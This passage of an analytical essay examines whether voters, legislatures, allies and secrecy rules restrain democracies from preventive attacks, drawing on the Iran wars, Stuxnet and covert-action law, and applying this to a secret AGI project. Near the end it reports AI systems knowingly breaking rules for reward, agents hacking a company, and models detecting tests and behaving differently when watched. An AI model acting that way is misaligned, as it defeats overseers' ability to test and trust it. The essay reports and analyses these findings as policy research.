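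Israeli voters restrained their government even less. Polls in June 2025 found that most Jewish Israelis supported the attack on Iran, while most Arab citizens opposed it. Israelis again strongly feared destruction, as Schweller's critics had noticed in earlier Israeli wars, and this time Iran had recently fired missiles at Israeli cities.

American voters eventually penalized the Republicans, who lost both houses of Congress in November 2026. Ian Kelly, a former American ambassador, told the German broadcaster DW that Trump's broken promise to avoid long wars had contributed heavily to the defeat, as ABP Live's *US-Iran War* reports. Vice President JD Vance also blamed the war, according to Arutz Sheva's *הסנאט דחה ניסיון להגביל את סמכות טראמפ לתקוף באיראן*, a Hebrew report on the Senate's November vote. But the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters angry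 about fuel prices may not have cared whether the war was preventive.

Individual Republicans gained little by opposing the war. Of the five House Republicans who had voted to limit it and ran again that November, four lost. Their defeats don't show that these votes hurt them, because members in close districts had the most reason to distance themselves from Trump and were also the most likely to lose. But the defeats do suggest that voters punished the party more than the people responsible. The Constitution barred Trump from running again, so he personally had less to lose.

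Israel's election on 27 October had a less clear result, with neither bloc winning a majority. The president gave Gadi Eisenkot, an opposition leader, the first chance to form a government. Hindustan Times' *US-Iran war LIVE* reports that Netanyahu's Likud remained the largest single party. The result does not show that Israelis punished Netanyahu for attacking Iran.

### What allies refused

In June 2025 the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, said that Israel had a right to defend itself. Allied governments were much less supportive of the 2026 war. In its first days, only Canada and Australia endorsed it as a way of ending Iran's nuclear programme. France, Germany and Britain avoided saying whether it was legal and called for more talks. Trump's recent threats over Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, had made European governments less willing to help him.

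Britain reportedly refused to let American forces use its bases for the attack because it thought the operation probably broke international law. This was a firmer legal restraint than in 2003, when Lord Goldsmith eventually cleared the invasion of Iraq. Saudi Arabia had also closed its airspace to aircraft attacking Iran. Neither decision stopped the operation, because the United States had aircraft carriers in the region, access to other bases and a capable partner in Israel.

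Iran's retaliation then brought some of those allies closer to the war. Within days of the first strikes, as Iranian drones and missiles hit Gulf countries, Britain let American forces use its bases for defensive strikes. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Bahrain later attacked Iran themselves. Early in the war, Anderson pointed out that Iran's attacks on its neighbours might give more countries a better legal case for fighting than the United States had at the start.

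An ally's refusal to help with a preventive attack is a weaker restraint because the ally may still have to help with the consequences, and a leader who foresees this can discount the refusal in advance. Britain kept its legal position but, because it refused only offensive use of its bases, lost much of its influence once the war began.

### Speed, secrecy and the size of the attack

Trump gave the final order for the 2026 attack aboard Air Force One on the afternoon of 27 February, and the first strikes came less than ten hours later. Only a small group could have known the date and the targets, but the decision to attack was much less secret. The United States had spent January and February assembling its largest force in the region since 2003, and anyone who followed the news could see that war was possible. Congress had time to vote on whether Trump could attack, but it held no vote.

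Israel's attack in June 2025 came with less warning, but the United States waited nine days before joining in. The best explanation for the lack of restraint therefore includes American law and custom as well as speed. The president could act first, and opponents had to assemble a majority afterwards, then a larger one to override his veto.

The same rules may have affected the size of the first attack. A single raid on three sites passes the Office of Legal Counsel's test for operations short of war far more easily than an invasion would, and it ends before the 60-day clock runs out. A president who wants to avoid a fight with Congress has a reason to choose a preventive strike over a preventive war. No evidence shows that this is why Trump kept the 2025 attack small, and his attack eight months later was not similarly limited. According to Just Security, he hoped in 2026 to repeat the quick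 success of the January raid that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

Control of funding may be the stronger restraint, because Congress can refuse to spend money without overriding a veto. In July Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth estimated that the war would cost $37.5 billion by the end of September, and the House took a first step towards providing $73 billion, largely to cover the war and replace weapons. The Senate did not immediately take up the measure. Lebanon24's *صلاحيات الحرب*, an Arabic summary of an American analysis, lists earlier cases in which Congress cut off money, including Cambodia in 1973 and Somalia in 1993. It identifies 11 December, when government funding runs out, as the next opportunity. Anderson (2026), in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*, still saw no simple way to end the conflict after the Democrats' victory.

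Trump considered another large attack after the elections but had not ordered one by early December. The election defeat may have made him more careful. He may also have been short of precision weapons, or have believed his own claim that the blockade was working well enough without bombing. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), an American legal blog, observed on the first day of the war that Congress and the public rarely restrain a president's use of force, and usually only after a disaster.

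When Congress tries to stop a war already under way, it also affects the enemy's calculations. Trump complained in June that a war powers resolution was undermining his negotiations with Iran. Kelly thought that Iranian leaders were holding out after the November elections in the hope that Congress would cut off funding for the war. A vote before February 2026 would not have given Iran this reason to wait, because there would have been no war for Congress to end.

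## Secret preventive action by democracies

The United States and Israel reportedly began to sabotage Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, seventeen years before they bombed the country openly. Voters, most legislators and most allies did not know about the sabotage. Congress had nothing to vote on, and no friendly government could refuse the use of its airfields.

Secret attacks fall outside Levy's definition of preventive war, but they can show whether the restraints on democracies still work when few people know enough to object.

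### The sabotage of Iran's centrifuges

The fullest early account of the Stuxnet attack is David Sanger's June 2012 report for the New York Times, reprinted in The Irish Times as *Obama 'sped up' Iran cyberattacks*. Sanger interviewed current and former officials over 18 months, and none would let him use their names. The Washington Post also attributed the attack to the United States and Israel that month, according to Small Wars Journal's *Stuxnet was Work of U.S. and Israeli Experts* (2012). The American government had never admitted using cyberweapons, and experts who studied the code could not tell who wrote it. The attribution therefore rests largely on anonymous officials, some of whom had worked on the programme and may have wanted credit for it.

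In 2006, President Bush began looking for a new way to stop Iran's uranium enrichment. Vice President Cheney urged him to consider bombing, but the administration reviewed the idea several times and concluded that bombing would inflame a region already at war, with uncertain results. European allies disagreed about sanctions because they would suffer losses themselves. Bush also had little credibility in accusing another country of seeking nuclear weapons after his false claims about Iraq. This restrained him, but it also made a secret attack more attractive than arguing publicly for action against Iran.

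General James Cartwright of the US Strategic Command and a group of intelligence officials proposed the sabotage. Bush was sceptical but approved it, under the code name Olympic Games. American officials brought in Israel partly for its expertise and its intelligence about the plant at Natanz. They also hoped that taking part and seeing the sabotage work would dissuade Israeli leaders from bombing Iran.

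Just before Barack Obama took office, Bush urged him to continue the programme. Obama did, receiving updates every few weeks and authorising each next step. The other participants Sanger names are Vice President Biden, the director and deputy director of the CIA, and Cartwright. Officials spread the testing over several national laboratories so that even trusted nuclear workers would not guess its purpose, much as in the Manhattan Project. Sanger does not report whether any member of Congress knew, though the law would normally have required the president to tell at least a few.

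Obama worried that if the United States admitted to using cyberweapons, other countries, terrorists or hackers could use the admission to justify their own attacks. He also warned his aides against overusing such weapons, and Sanger notes that no country's infrastructure depended more on computers than America's. But Obama told his aides that if the sabotage failed, there would be no time for sanctions and diplomacy, and Israel might start a war that spread across the region.

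In the summer of 2010 the code escaped from Natanz and spread around the world, where security researchers named it Stuxnet. Obama asked his advisers whether to shut the programme down. They could not tell him how much Iran knew, or whether a change made by the Israelis had caused the escape, but he ordered the attacks to continue. Israel was the only ally in a position to object, but it was a partner in the attacks.

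According to Sanger's sources, a further attack within weeks disabled nearly 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges then running. *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (D'Ascanio, 2015) reprints an assessment by a research group, the Institute for Science and International Security, which found that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges earlier, in late 2009 or early 2010. The institute considered Stuxnet a reasonable but uncertain explanation, since these machines often broke anyway. If both accounts describe the same loss, it happened before the code escaped, and Obama's decision to continue achieved less than the officials claimed.

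The administration estimated internally that it had delayed Iran by 18 months to two years. Some experts inside and outside the government doubted this, because enrichment had steadily recovered. By 2012 Iran had enough material, if enriched further, for five or more weapons.

### What happened after the exposure

The exposure seems to have done Obama little political harm. In June 2012 much of the anger in Washington was about the leak rather than the attack. Senator John McCain accused the White House of giving away secrets to make the president look strong, and the attorney general assigned two prosecutors to investigate. Obama won re-election five months later. Cartwright pleaded guilty in 2016 to lying to investigators about his contacts with reporters, and Obama pardoned him the following January.

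This is weak evidence about how voters would react to a more violent operation, because the sabotage had no reported deaths and many Americans may have preferred it to a war. But it suggests that exposure alone doesn't necessarily bring a large political penalty.

Iran responded cautiously at first. It denied that Stuxnet had hit its enrichment plants, then said it had contained the code. In late 2010 President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted to problems with a "limited number" of centrifuges. A government that wants to look strong has reasons to hide such damage, which helps the attacker keep the attack secret. Iran announced a military cyber unit in 2011. American prosecutors later charged seven Iranians working for their government with attacking the websites of dozens of American companies, mainly banks, between late 2011 and 2013. Those attacks may have been retaliation for Stuxnet, but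 resentment of sanctions is another possible motive.

### Who has to know

Congress wrote most of the current rules on covert action in 1991, after the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran and used the proceeds to support rebels in Nicaragua. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* defines covert action as government activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while keeping the American role hidden. The president must first sign a "finding" that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency, the written finding can follow within 48 hours. A finding cannot authorise past actions or anything that would break American law.

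The president must normally report a finding to the intelligence committees of both houses before the action begins. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the president can tell only eight people: the leaders of both parties in each house and the senior member of each party on each committee. The Congressional Research Service (2013) calls them the "Gang of Eight". The other committee members must receive a general description, and after 180 days the president must either give them access or explain in writing why not. The president can also delay telling anyone in Congress, but must then give the committees a full report "in a timely fashion" with the reasons for the delay.

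None of these legislators can veto the operation. They can object in private or try to persuade Congress to deny funding, which would bar intelligence agencies from spending money on it. But most of the colleagues whose votes they need do not know about the operation, and they cannot lawfully explain it in open debate. The rules do require a signed document, which makes it harder for a president to deny responsibility later. They also let a few experienced critics point out a bad plan.

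"Traditional" military activities do not count as covert action. For years, lawyers disputed whether this exception included secret military operations in computer networks. Congress settled the dispute in August 2018 by classing clandestine military cyber operations as traditional military activities in the annual defence act. The act describes these operations as intended not to be "apparent or acknowledged publicly", almost the same words that define covert action. That year, President Trump reportedly signed a secret directive that let the Pentagon approve many such operations with less review by other departments.

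| | Covert action | Clandestine military cyber operation |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorises it | The president, in a written finding | The president or the secretary of defense |
| Who in Congress hears of it | The intelligence committees, or eight leaders | The armed services and appropriations committees |
| When they hear | Normally before it starts | Within 48 hours afterwards, if it is a sensitive operation |

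Under the cyber rules, more legislators may learn of an operation, but too late to object beforehand. A president could now probably order something like Olympic Games through the military without a finding. The change is reasonable to defend because cyber units may need to act within hours, and requiring a finding for every response to hackers would be impractical. But the act sets no separate standard for a long-planned attack on another country's nuclear plant, where there is ample time to tell Congress first.

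### How often the United States acted in secret

In *Covert Regime Change*, O'Rourke (2018) counts 64 covert and six overt American attempts to replace foreign governments between 1947 and 1989. The covert attempts included coups, assassination plots, aid to rebels and secret funding for parties in foreign elections. She classes 25 of them as preventive, meaning they aimed to stop a country from doing something that might make it more dangerous later, usually joining the Soviet side.

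O'Rourke's category is much broader than Levy's and includes funding for friendly parties in France, Italy and Japan, which is not a preventive strike. Her count shows that American presidents often acted in secret because of fears about the future, but it does not show how often they would otherwise have gone to war.

The covert attempts put an American-backed government in power 39 per cent of the time, and the overt ones did so about two-thirds of the time. If a leader values success at 100, the covert option is worth 39 and the overt one about 67, before any losses. Secrecy is then the better choice only if it saves at least 28 in casualties, retaliation and political penalties. The comparison is rough because there were only six overt attempts and presidents chose open force when they expected to win quickly.

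Secrecy often failed too. In more than 70 per cent of the covert cases, someone publicly accused the United States of interfering at the time. With the political penalty of 40 from the earlier two-period example, a 70 per cent chance of exposure makes the expected penalty 28, just low enough for the leader to attack. A denial that half the public believes could reduce it to 14, so a leader can escape most of the penalty without perfect secrecy.

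O'Rourke explains the attempts mainly by security interests. In *Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021), Jenna Jordan objects that this theory leaves out domestic politics, on which deniability depends, even though deniability is central to all the cases. Joshua Rovner suggests that leaders may try operations that are unlikely to succeed because they expect to avoid the blame. If he is right, secrecy lets democratic leaders take risks they would not defend in public.

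### Attacks on elected governments

Forsythe (1992) lists six elected governments that the United States targeted with forcible covert action, or the threat of it, during the Cold War: Iran, Guatemala, Indonesia, Brazil, Chile and Nicaragua. These cases pose a problem for theories of why democracies do not fight each other, which rely on many of the same restraints as the claim that democracies avoid preventive war.

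Chile is the case scholars have studied most closely. The socialist Salvador Allende won the presidency in 1970. According to the National Security Archive, President Nixon and his advisers met three days after Allende's inauguration to discuss how to bring him down. Nixon ordered aggressive measures while keeping a "very cool and very correct" public attitude. His stated reason for hiding the measures was that open hostility would help Allende rally Chilean nationalists, which is a concern about public opinion in Chile rather than in the United States.

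The CIA's part in Allende's overthrow is easy to exaggerate. The agency tried to instigate a coup in 1970. According to *What Constitutes Successful Covert Action?*, it did not instigate the coup of September 1973 but knew of the plotting and probably appeared to condone it. Lockhart finds in *How Effective Are Covert Operations?* that the agency's earlier interference in Chilean elections was modestly effective at best.

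In *Overt Peace, Covert War?*, Downes and Lilley (2010) used declassified documents on covert U.S. intervention in Chile to test three theories of democratic peace. If democratic leaders share a norm against attacking other democracies, they should have respected it in secret too. If checks and balances restrain leaders, they should have stopped the intervention. Downes and Lilley found that the case fits both theories badly. It fits better with selectorate theory, which assumes that leaders mainly want to keep the supporters who hold them in office, and so avoid public failures. But that theory doesn't explain why officials went ahead with operations that were likely to fail and likely to become public.

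In *Stasis or Decay?*, Poznansky (2013) tries to reconcile such cases with the democratic peace. He argues that officials leave another democracy alone if they expect it to remain democratic, but may use covert force against it if they expect it to collapse into dictatorship, because the usual restraints then no longer apply. He tests this on American policy towards Chile from 1963 to 1973.

In an exchange quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Debating Covert Intervention and the Democratic Peace* (2015), Tarak Barkawi called a later version of the argument a "get out of jail free" card because it adopts the categories that American leaders used to justify attacking elected governments. This objection is strongest if officials predicted a democracy's collapse only after deciding to act against it. Poznansky's theory would be more convincing if officials made their forecasts before deciding to act,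 and if they left alone elected governments they disliked just as much but expected to survive.

Even if Poznansky is right, the restraint he describes offers little protection against preventive action. A leader who fears a power shift is already pessimistic about what a rival will do. If a forecast that the rival's democracy will decay is enough to remove its protection as a democracy, the restraint weakens as the leader's fear grows.

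### Whom leaders were hiding from

One defence of democratic restraint is that leaders would not hide an attack unless they expected the public to condemn it. Crandall, Cox and colleagues, in *Covert operations, wars, detainee destinations, and the psychology of democratic peace*, argue that concern for legitimacy keeps democracies from openly attacking each other, so they use covert force instead. *Democracy, Foreign Forces, and War* adds that democratic institutions may have prevented full-scale wars by forcing presidents to act in secret, although they could not prevent the covert action.

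Operations usually have to be small to stay secret. O'Rourke found that an attempt large enough to overthrow a powerful state is very hard to hide. Sabotaging Iran's centrifuges did far less harm than bombing the country would have. If fear of the public's reaction led Bush and Obama to choose sabotage, that restraint saved lives even though it did not stop the attack.

But secrecy is poor evidence that these officials feared the public. Sanger's sources describe worries about retaliation, precedent and an Israeli war, and Nixon's stated concern was Chilean nationalism. Officials may have worried about voters without admitting it. Still, rulers with no voters to fear have also hidden their attacks. O'Rourke notes that the Republic of Venice, an oligarchy, planned or attempted about 200 foreign assassinations between 1415 and 1525.

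The public may also object less than this defence assumes. *Democratic Peace and Covert Military Force* (Carnegie, Kertzer and Yarhi-Milo 2023) reports a survey experiment in which people were more favourable to covert force against democracies than democratic peace theory implies. Leaders may therefore be using secrecy to avoid a penalty that is smaller than they think, or to hide their actions mainly from foreigners.

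Joseph and Malis (2026) argue in *Cover Stories* that when people know they cannot see much of what their government does, they may infer covert action from a convenient result and punish the leader even without proof. Governments then stage public measures to explain the result, as Eisenhower did before the 1954 coup in Guatemala. People can draw this inference only if they notice the result, and they are much more likely to notice the fall of a president than a broken centrifuge in a closed plant.

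Secret action also does not reliably replace open war. In four of O'Rourke's six overt cases, the United States used open force only after a covert attempt had failed. The sabotage of Natanz may have helped postpone an attack on Iran, but it did not prevent one.

The evidence suggests that secrecy lets leaders evade most of the restraint on small attacks, while large attacks remain difficult mainly because they are hard to hide. How large an attack leaders can hide depends on technology. Before the Olympic Games cyber operation, the United States would have needed bombs or saboteurs to do the same damage. If AI lets a few people do much more harm unnoticed, attacks could become larger without becoming easier for voters to see.

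## An AI lead held by a secretive government project

Since early 2025, researchers have debated whether states would attack a rival to stop it from building very advanced AI. Most of them treat each state as a single actor, so they say little about voters, legislators and military lawyers. These people would matter a great deal if a small, classified project inside a democratic government held the lead.

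### Would states attack over AI?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state racing for a monopoly on superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival. If the state kept control of the system, it could dominate everyone else, and if it lost control, the system might kill everyone. Rivals would therefore disable the project before it was finished. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and says it already exists.

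Rivals would first spy on the project, then perhaps secretly degrade its training runs or make its chips fail more often. Training is unpredictable even without interference, so the owner might mistake sabotage for a bug. If sabotage failed, rivals could openly attack the cooling and power systems, and finally fire missiles at the data centres, though Hendrycks and his co-authors think missiles are probably unnecessary. They doubt that the owner could protect itself. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and spies and hackers could still get in.

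Most of these actions would be covert operations or preventive strikes rather than preventive war. Hendrycks and his co-authors cite Stuxnet as a model, and it did little political harm to the president who ordered it. They are therefore predicting the kind of attack that voters and legislators are least able to stop.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, restates the argument as three claims: China will expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, China will then resort to sabotage, and the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. If each claim had a 70 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, sabotage or the threat of it would stop an American project only about a third of the time. Whether Washington would back down also depends on domestic politics, since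 voters sometimes punish leaders for giving in to a threat.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, are more sceptical that war would follow. They consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables in their framework:

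- the kind of power shift that leaders expect
- how well an attack would work
- what the attack would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway

Neither regime type nor domestic politics is one of the four factors in the framework, though political penalties could count among the costs of an attack. Burdette and Demelash cite Jessica Weeks's 2008 article on how elites in some autocracies can punish their leaders.

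An earlier version of *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* works through three scenarios and concludes that war is unlikely, but more likely if a state is trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than if it is trying to prevent one. The later version reaches the same conclusion about preventive attacks.

The earlier two-period example suggests one reason for this. Suppose the holder of a monopoly has a 0.9 chance of winning a war now and expects this to fall to 0.5. An attack is worth 170 to it and peace at most 160, so it attacks unless the political penalty is at least 10. Suppose instead that a state without AGI has an even chance of winning now and expects to have no chance once its rival succeeds. A war now is worth 50 + 50 − 10 = 90 to it, while peace could be worth up to 110, with 100 now and 10 later. This state faces a steeper decline but has less reason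 to attack, because it is more likely to lose a war now.

The example also shows why war might be unlikely overall. If each side loses *c* instead of 10 in a war, an attack is worth 180 − *c* to the monopolist and peace is worth up to 150 + *c*, so the monopolist attacks only if *c* is below 15. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so each could easily lose more than that in a war between them. Covert sabotage might lead to far smaller losses.

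Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that an attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a similar gamble would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. An AI race could also make a war over Taiwan more likely, because Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

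Much depends on what leaders believe AGI can do. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that even AGI could not reliably disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, which could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep vital systems off networks. He adds that the attacker could never properly test its plan. Karl Mueller replies in effect that a leader who wrongly believed a disarming attack was possible might still strike to prevent it.

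There is some evidence that this belief would also weaken domestic restraints. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the American government after the development of an AGI. Those who thought that AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. People in an exercise may be bolder than officials with real responsibility, but the finding suggests that the officials most inclined to attack will also be the most impatient with anyone who wants time to object.

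### Planning to stop a Chinese AGI

In *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government use a scenario exercise to work out at what point, and by what means, it might step in against a Chinese AGI programme. He also wants it to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China develops AGI first, and to open diplomatic channels with China about AI.

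Stokes thinks that in some circumstances the government should consider military strikes on Chinese data centres, possibly before China has AGI. Officials would have to weigh the risk of a general war. At an online event, Stokes said that agencies should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions, according to a South China Morning Post report quoted in *Quick Luddite Notes*. The blogger, ludditus, accused him of wanting to start another war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, also warned against striking Chinese data centres.

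These critics are right that planning can make an attack easier to order. But it can also reveal that an attack is a bad idea, as Robert Johnson's study of China's nuclear programme did in 1963 and 1964. If officials learned from an exercise how little they knew about Chinese data centres, or how quickly China could rebuild them, the case against a strike would be stronger.

Stokes himself gives reasons for caution. He argues that a country with AGI would not automatically become dominant, because it might fail to turn the technology into wealth and military strength. He also thinks AGI may arrive gradually and without any clear sign. If so, officials could not easily tell when their last chance to attack was near, and those who wanted to attack could claim at any time that it had come.

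Mueller has since proposed a less aggressive approach with RAND colleague Frelinger. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026) advises the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons, whoever gets AGI first. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* similarly favours mutual restraint and assurance over threats of preventive war. Both approaches would reduce what a leader expects to lose by waiting.

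### Proposals for a government project

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI. That year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Supporters hope such a project would keep the technology away from authoritarian rivals. They also argue for it on security grounds. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND finding that, without state help, companies may be unable to stop determined governments from stealing their models.

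Hendrycks and his co-authors oppose the commission's proposal. They imagine the government using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it direct private industry, to send chips to a guarded compound in the desert. They argue that China could watch the compound by satellite and would probably attack or sabotage it rather than accept American dominance. The classified project would also be hard to staff, because a large fraction of the top researchers would have to be Chinese nationals.

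No government had announced such a project by October 2026. The nearest American equivalent was the Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered in November 2025. His order compared it with the Manhattan Project, but the mission's main purpose was to combine the national laboratories' computers and data for scientific research. The Defense Department was mostly buying AI from companies. In July 2025 it announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

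A government could run an AI project in secret, but the project would have trouble overtaking AI companies unnoticed because it would need many of the same researchers and chips. A government would more likely gain a secret lead by taking over work that a company has already begun, or by classifying the most capable version of the company's model.

### Who would know?

The public would probably know that a very large AI project existed, because its data centres would need a lot of land and electricity. Finding out what its systems could do would be much harder. Rendall et al. point out that AI capabilities can't be counted like aircraft or missiles, and that even experts often measure them badly. Voters might know that their government was building advanced AI without knowing that it was months away from a decisive advantage, or that officials were discussing how to use it.

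Foreign spies might know more about a secret AI project than American voters do. *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* (Perrigo) reports that the American data centres at risk include those where companies hope to build radically more powerful models. Soviet agents learned a great deal about the atomic bomb while most members of Congress knew nothing of it. If the same thing happened with AI, China would have reason to fear an American attack, and few Americans would know enough to oppose one.

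Secrecy also makes it harder to reassure a rival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the United States could reduce the risk of preventive war by showing that it would not use a decisive AI advantage to trample other countries. Even a modest increase in their confidence in American restraint might prevent an attack. Chinese officials could not check limits that existed only in a classified order. Public laws and hearings could help make the promise credible, since a president would find a public commitment harder to break than a private one.

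National security agencies already hide much of their work from legislators, courts and the public. *The Double Black Box* (2025), by Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, examines what could happen if they rely on AI whose reasoning they do not understand. Even people with full security clearance may then be unable to find out why the government reached a decision.

Suppose an AI system estimates an 80 per cent chance that a Chinese project will be able to disable American missiles within four months. If a senator on the intelligence committee asked how the system reached that figure, officials might not know. By contrast, the State Department analysts who disputed the claim about Iraq's aluminium tubes could give reasons that others could check.

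Deeks has proposed regulating the riskiest national security uses of AI somewhat like covert action, with approval by the president and notice to Congress. This would create a record and identify a responsible person. But legislators would have no veto, as with covert action.

AI might also make secret programmes easier to inspect. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that rival states could let an AI system examine each other's facilities and report only whether each state was keeping to agreed limits. Congress could use the same method to check a classified project without learning its technical secrets. But legislators would need good reason to trust the inspecting system, which someone outside the project should build.

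### Who would have to consent?

Congress would have to consent to a project that needed a great deal of public money. According to Hendrycks and his co-authors, the Manhattan Project took 0.4 per cent of American GDP. In an economy of about $30 trillion, the same share would be $120 billion, more than the entire American intelligence budget in 2024. Officials could not easily hide that sum in a larger request, as the War Department did in the 1940s.

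However, companies are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. If the government took control of these privately funded computers, it might need little new money from Congress. Congress is therefore a much stronger restraint on a project that builds its own data centres than on one that borrows or commandeers them.

Voting to fund a project also doesn't mean approving an attack. Legislators might fund an AI programme to stay ahead of China and learn only later that officials were considering using it against Chinese laboratories. A president who wanted to sabotage those laboratories could probably order a clandestine military cyber operation and tell a few committees afterwards. An open war should require a vote in Congress, but the president could start one without it, as Trump did against Iran.

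The United States also depends on allies and partners for hardware. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the smallest features on them. If the Taiwanese and Dutch governments feared a preventive war, they could cut off supplies. But the chips already in American data centres would keep working for years, longer than a short lead would last. Taiwan would also be reluctant to defy the country it relies on for protection.

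Hendrycks and his co-authors want the United States to make more chips at home, partly because China might attack Taiwan. This would also reduce the influence of the allies that now supply its chips. A joint off-switch, which they also mention, could give foreign governments more influence. If several governments had to approve the continued operation of a large AI system, each would have something like Britain's wartime veto over the use of the atomic bomb. But their leaders might consent as readily as Churchill did.

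### Who could refuse?

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove one of the oldest limits on rulers, their need for other people's cooperation. A leader who wants to seize power needs soldiers to enforce orders and officials to run the state, and these people can refuse. If AI could do their jobs, a much smaller group might succeed. The paper warns about AI systems loyal to one leader, systems with loyalties that their developers have hidden, and a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

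They are writing about coups, but a leader planning a preventive attack also needs cooperation. In 2003 Admiral Boyce would not send British troops to Iraq without a clear assurance that the war was lawful. Human hackers preparing to sabotage a foreign laboratory might ask for the same assurance, but AI agents doing that work might not unless someone had designed them to.

Past cases suggest that this would remove a fairly weak restraint. Boyce got his assurance, and neither Elizabeth Wilmshurst's resignation over Iraq nor the Chicago scientists' doubts about the bomb prevented an attack. Still, leaders may avoid giving orders they expect subordinates to refuse, and attacks that were never proposed would leave little evidence for historians.

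AI would also replace some kinds of cooperation sooner than others. A president would still need thousands of sailors, pilots and mechanics to invade a country or blockade its ports, but might need only a handful of people for a secret cyberattack.

### Who could leak?

The larger a project is, the more people can reveal it. If *n* people know who ordered a secret attack, and each has an independent chance *p* of telling the public in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so within three years is

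1 − (1 − *p*)^(3*n*).

The table assumes that *p* is 1 in 10,000 and that the leader's political penalty for exposure is 40, as in the earlier example.

| People who know | Chance of exposure within three years | Expected political penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 26% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 95% | 38 |

In that example, the leader attacks if the expected penalty is below 30, and so would attack if 1,000 people knew about it but not if 10,000 did. If AI replaced nine in ten of the engineers and analysts involved, it could remove this restraint even if the law and voters' views stayed the same.

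The probabilities are invented, and real leaks are not independent, because one leak can encourage others. Most people on a large project may also know little about its purpose, as on the Manhattan Project. But the comparison shows why the number of people who know the purpose matters more than the total number working on the project.

Automation could create new ways for a secret to get out. The world learned of Stuxnet because the code spread beyond its target, not because an insider leaked it. AI agents might leave evidence in a target's computers, or keep records that a later administration could publish. Such evidence would help punish those responsible, but it would usually emerge too late to stop the attack.

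### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If AI replaces people who might have refused to break the law, its developers could try to make the AI refuse as well. Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose this in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They warn that AI agents loyal only to their users could do illegal things that most human employees would refuse to do. They want designers to make agents follow the law even when ordered not to, and think this matters especially for agents that exercise government power.

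An AI system that refuses unlawful orders could in principle restrain a leader better than human employees do, because every copy would refuse and the leader could not find a more obedient one. Congress could make lawful behaviour a condition of funding a government AI project, and could require outside testers to check the system before the government used it.

One obstacle is that developers cannot yet make AI follow rules reliably. Rendall and his co-authors cite evidence of systems knowingly breaking rules in pursuit of reward, including investigations of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face. They add that leading systems can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result. A model might therefore refuse to carry out an illegal attack in every test but still carry one out in real use.

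The people running a secret project could also train a second version without the restriction. To prevent this, some other institution would need to control changes to the model, or at least be able to detect them. That is hard to arrange in a project whose main purpose is to limit control to a few people.

Even if the design worked perfectly, the AI would still need to know what the law forbids. An AI told to follow the Justice Department's interpretation would have accepted that the president could bomb Iran in June 2025 without asking Congress, while one told to follow the UN Charter as most international lawyers read it would probably have refused to take part. American courts usually decline to settle such disputes, so whoever chose which legal authority the AI followed would be deciding a question that judges have avoided.

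Law-following AI is therefore more promising as a restraint on plainly illegal acts than on preventive war. It might refuse to hide an operation from committees that have a legal right to know, or to spend money that Congress has denied. That would be valuable, because these are the rules a secret project could otherwise evade most easily. But the AI would not stop an attack that the president's lawyers had approved.

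### A Chinese project

China does not seem to be running a crash programme to build AGI. Stokes describes the country's approach as a messy and changing mixture in which AGI is becoming a higher priority for the government but does not guide Chinese AI as it does Silicon Valley. Rendall et al. agree that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If it did start a secret project, though, foreigners would have less public information to help them discover it.

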